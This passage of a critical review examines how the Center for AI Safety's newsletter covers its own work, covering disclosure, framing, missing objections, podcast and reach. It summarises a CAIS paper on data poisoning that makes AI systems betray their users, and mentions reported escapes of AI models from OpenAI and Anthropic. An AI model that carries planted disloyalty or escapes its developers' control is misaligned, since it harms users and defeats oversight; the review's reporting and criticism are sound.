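- #52 led with a virology test for AI models, made mainly by researchers at CAIS and the biosecurity group SecureBio.
- #53 announced the winners of a CAIS competition for safety benchmarks.

Two more issues led with CAIS projects that autumn. Issue #65 covered the Remote Labor Index, another collaboration with Scale AI, and #66 covered the AI Dashboard, a website where CAIS ranks AI models.

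In all eight, the writers told readers about CAIS's part in the work. In #49 they introduced Hendrycks as the director of CAIS and named his co-authors, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's Alexandr Wang. The AI Frontiers articles they recommended in #51 included one by Katzke and Gideon Futerman, and they noted in brackets that Katzke was "also an author of this newsletter".

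They were less careful about this in passing references. In #47, they reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had set a record on Humanity's Last Exam, in a sentence that did not mention CAIS's role in creating the exam. Regular readers could have known about that role from #46, two weeks earlier, but new subscribers probably did not.

CAIS also tends to describe its own findings generously. In #48 it wrote that a CAIS paper challenged the view of language models as passive tools by "showing" that they have "coherent and structured value systems". It is a hard question whether a model's answers about its preferences amount to values, and "showing" makes it sound settled. CAIS was more careful in #52's story about the virology test, where it wrote that the results "suggest" AI has overtaken human experts in practical virology knowledge. But in the summary at the top of the issue, it wrote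 without qualification that AI now outperforms the experts.

The story on the Remote Labor Index called it "the first benchmark of its kind" because it uses paid computer work from real professions such as architecture and video game design. The best AI agents could complete at most 2.5% of the projects, though CAIS added that they were "improving steadily". This shows that CAIS publishes findings that make AI look weak, at least when the findings are its own.

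The longest story in #66, at three and a half minutes of audio, was about the AI Dashboard. CAIS explained that it runs the same tests on every model and ranks the models by average score, in separate tables for text, vision and risk. It said this allows "apples-to-apples comparisons". That is true of each individual test, but the average also depends on which tests CAIS includes, and a different selection could change the ranking.

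### Is there any criticism?

The story on *Superintelligence Strategy* in #49 ran for just over five minutes. The paper argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, would threaten the survival of rival states, which might therefore attack one another's AI projects. It says this threat would deter countries from racing ahead, much as nuclear weapons deter war, and calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The story's headings follow the three parts of the paper's strategy: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Although a proposal that relies on the threat of sabotage between nuclear powers surely invites objections, the story has no heading for them.

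Issue #74, from June 2026, is a clearer example because CAIS covered its own paper right after the Pope's letter on AI. Three of the four main paragraphs about the letter included criticism or an awkward question, such as the complaint that it "dodges" hard questions about machines surpassing human intelligence.

The next story was about CAIS's paper on "AI betrayal", which argues that countries, companies and individuals all have reasons to turn other people's AI systems against their users. For example, an adversary could put text or images with hidden patterns online, and a developer might accidentally collect them as training data. Developers cannot check everything they collect, so they can never be sure that a model is loyal. The paper claims that fear of betrayal is useful because it will make people slower to hand important tasks to AI.

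CAIS explained all this clearly in six main paragraphs, but it quoted no critics and raised no objections of its own. One of its examples of betrayal was a country making an enemy's autonomous weapons fire on their own side. CAIS did not ask whether such sabotage could start or widen a war, which would matter a great deal to an argument that betrayal makes the world more stable. The story ended by recommending the full paper. The paper was new and critics may not have responded yet, but the Pope's letter was also recent, having come out only the week before.

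CAIS did the same with its extinction statement in #9, where it quoted nobody who disagreed. It has covered criticism of other organisations, as in #37, which had a main story headed "Recent Criticisms of OpenAI and Anthropic". Criticism of CAIS does not appear in any heading in the podcast notes from #11 to #68.

### Political interests

The newsletter's best disclosure of CAIS's own involvement came in its coverage of SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and take steps to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. CAIS led issue #42 with the veto and stated in the first paragraph that the CAIS Action Fund, its political advocacy affiliate, had co-sponsored the bill. Readers needed to know this because a California bill's sponsors can be outside groups that help draft and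 promote it.

CAIS also reported Newsom's argument that the bill ignored whether an AI system was used in high-risk settings. In its earlier story on SB 1047, in #40, it set out to cover both the technology industry's opposition and the support from AI experts. CAIS therefore seems more willing to report objections to a bill it supports than to a paper it has written. It may have had no choice, though, since explaining a veto requires giving the governor's reasons.

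At other times CAIS has openly taken a position within a news story. When seven AI companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House in July 2023, CAIS said in issue #16 that it supported the commitments and called them "timely and technically well-informed." Readers can easily allow for this because they can see whose opinion it is.

The choice of stories is harder for outsiders to judge, because the AI Safety Newsletter's About page has only Substack's stock text, such as "Never miss an update", and no policy on what CAIS covers or when it discloses an interest. When issue #86 led with CAIS's own statement against Anthropic, for example, readers could not tell whether an independent editor would have put it first.

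The newsletter would be worse if it left out CAIS's own work. CAIS does a good deal of relevant research, its staff can explain that research accurately, and readers know who is writing. But CAIS also wants more regulation and more money for safety research, and those aims may affect which news it picks and how it frames it, even when every fact is correct. Its disclosure is mostly good, but its habit of leaving out objections is a bigger problem. Readers can trust the newsletter to explain what a CAIS paper claims, but will need other sources to judge whether the paper is right.

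### Email, forums and the podcast

Most readers presumably get the newsletter by email through Substack, but CAIS has also posted copies on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. The Effective Altruism Forum has most of the first 33 issues, up to April 2024. Cross-posting to LessWrong continued until at least October 2025, when issue #64 appeared there. It is unclear whether CAIS still cross-posts.

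The podcast is free on Spotify and Apple Podcasts. A company called TYPE III AUDIO narrates it, almost certainly with a synthetic voice. The Center for AI Safety's feed labels the recordings "ai_narration" and lists creation times between 11:20 and 11:22 on 16 August 2023 for #11 to #19, although those recordings last nearly two hours in total. The timestamps also suggest that the podcast began that month, four months after the newsletter, and that CAIS added the older issues all at once.

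New podcast episodes usually came out within a day or so of the written issue. The podcast lapsed in early 2026. In April, its latest episode was still #68, even though CAIS had published two more issues in March. It has since resumed.

The same feed carries readings of research papers, all with Hendrycks as an author. CAIS added three in August 2023, including a reading of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that lasts just over three hours. In March 2025 it added standard and expert versions of *Superintelligence Strategy*, the day before #49 covered the paper.

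### How many people does it reach?

The AI Safety Newsletter's subscription page listed "over 23,000 subscribers" on 29 May 2026. This is a rounded minimum for a single date, so it cannot show how fast the audience has grown or whether CAIS lost readers because of gaps between issues.

The subscriber count is also a poor measure of how many people read the newsletter. Many people stay subscribed to free newsletters that they leave unopened for months. But the count leaves out anyone who reads on the web without subscribing, listens to the podcast or finds a copy on a forum.

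The likes on Substack give a slight indication of which issues people responded to. Soon after #86 came out, the Center for AI Safety's front page showed between 16 and 56 likes for each of the latest twelve issues. The average was about 35, or one for every 650 subscribers. No issue had more than eight comments. Most people who read an email never click a like button, so these numbers do not mean that few people read the issues.

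Readers seem to respond more to incidents than to politics. The four issues with the most likes were #78 to #81, from August to mid-September 2026. They led with AI models escaping from OpenAI and Anthropic, the cyberattacks that followed, AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. The issue on the American midterm elections had the fewest likes, though it was only a few weeks old and may still have been gaining them.

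Likes and subscriptions do not measure the newsletter's influence, because one reader on a legislator's staff could matter more than a thousand who already agree with CAIS. CAIS does not appear to have published anything about who its subscribers are.
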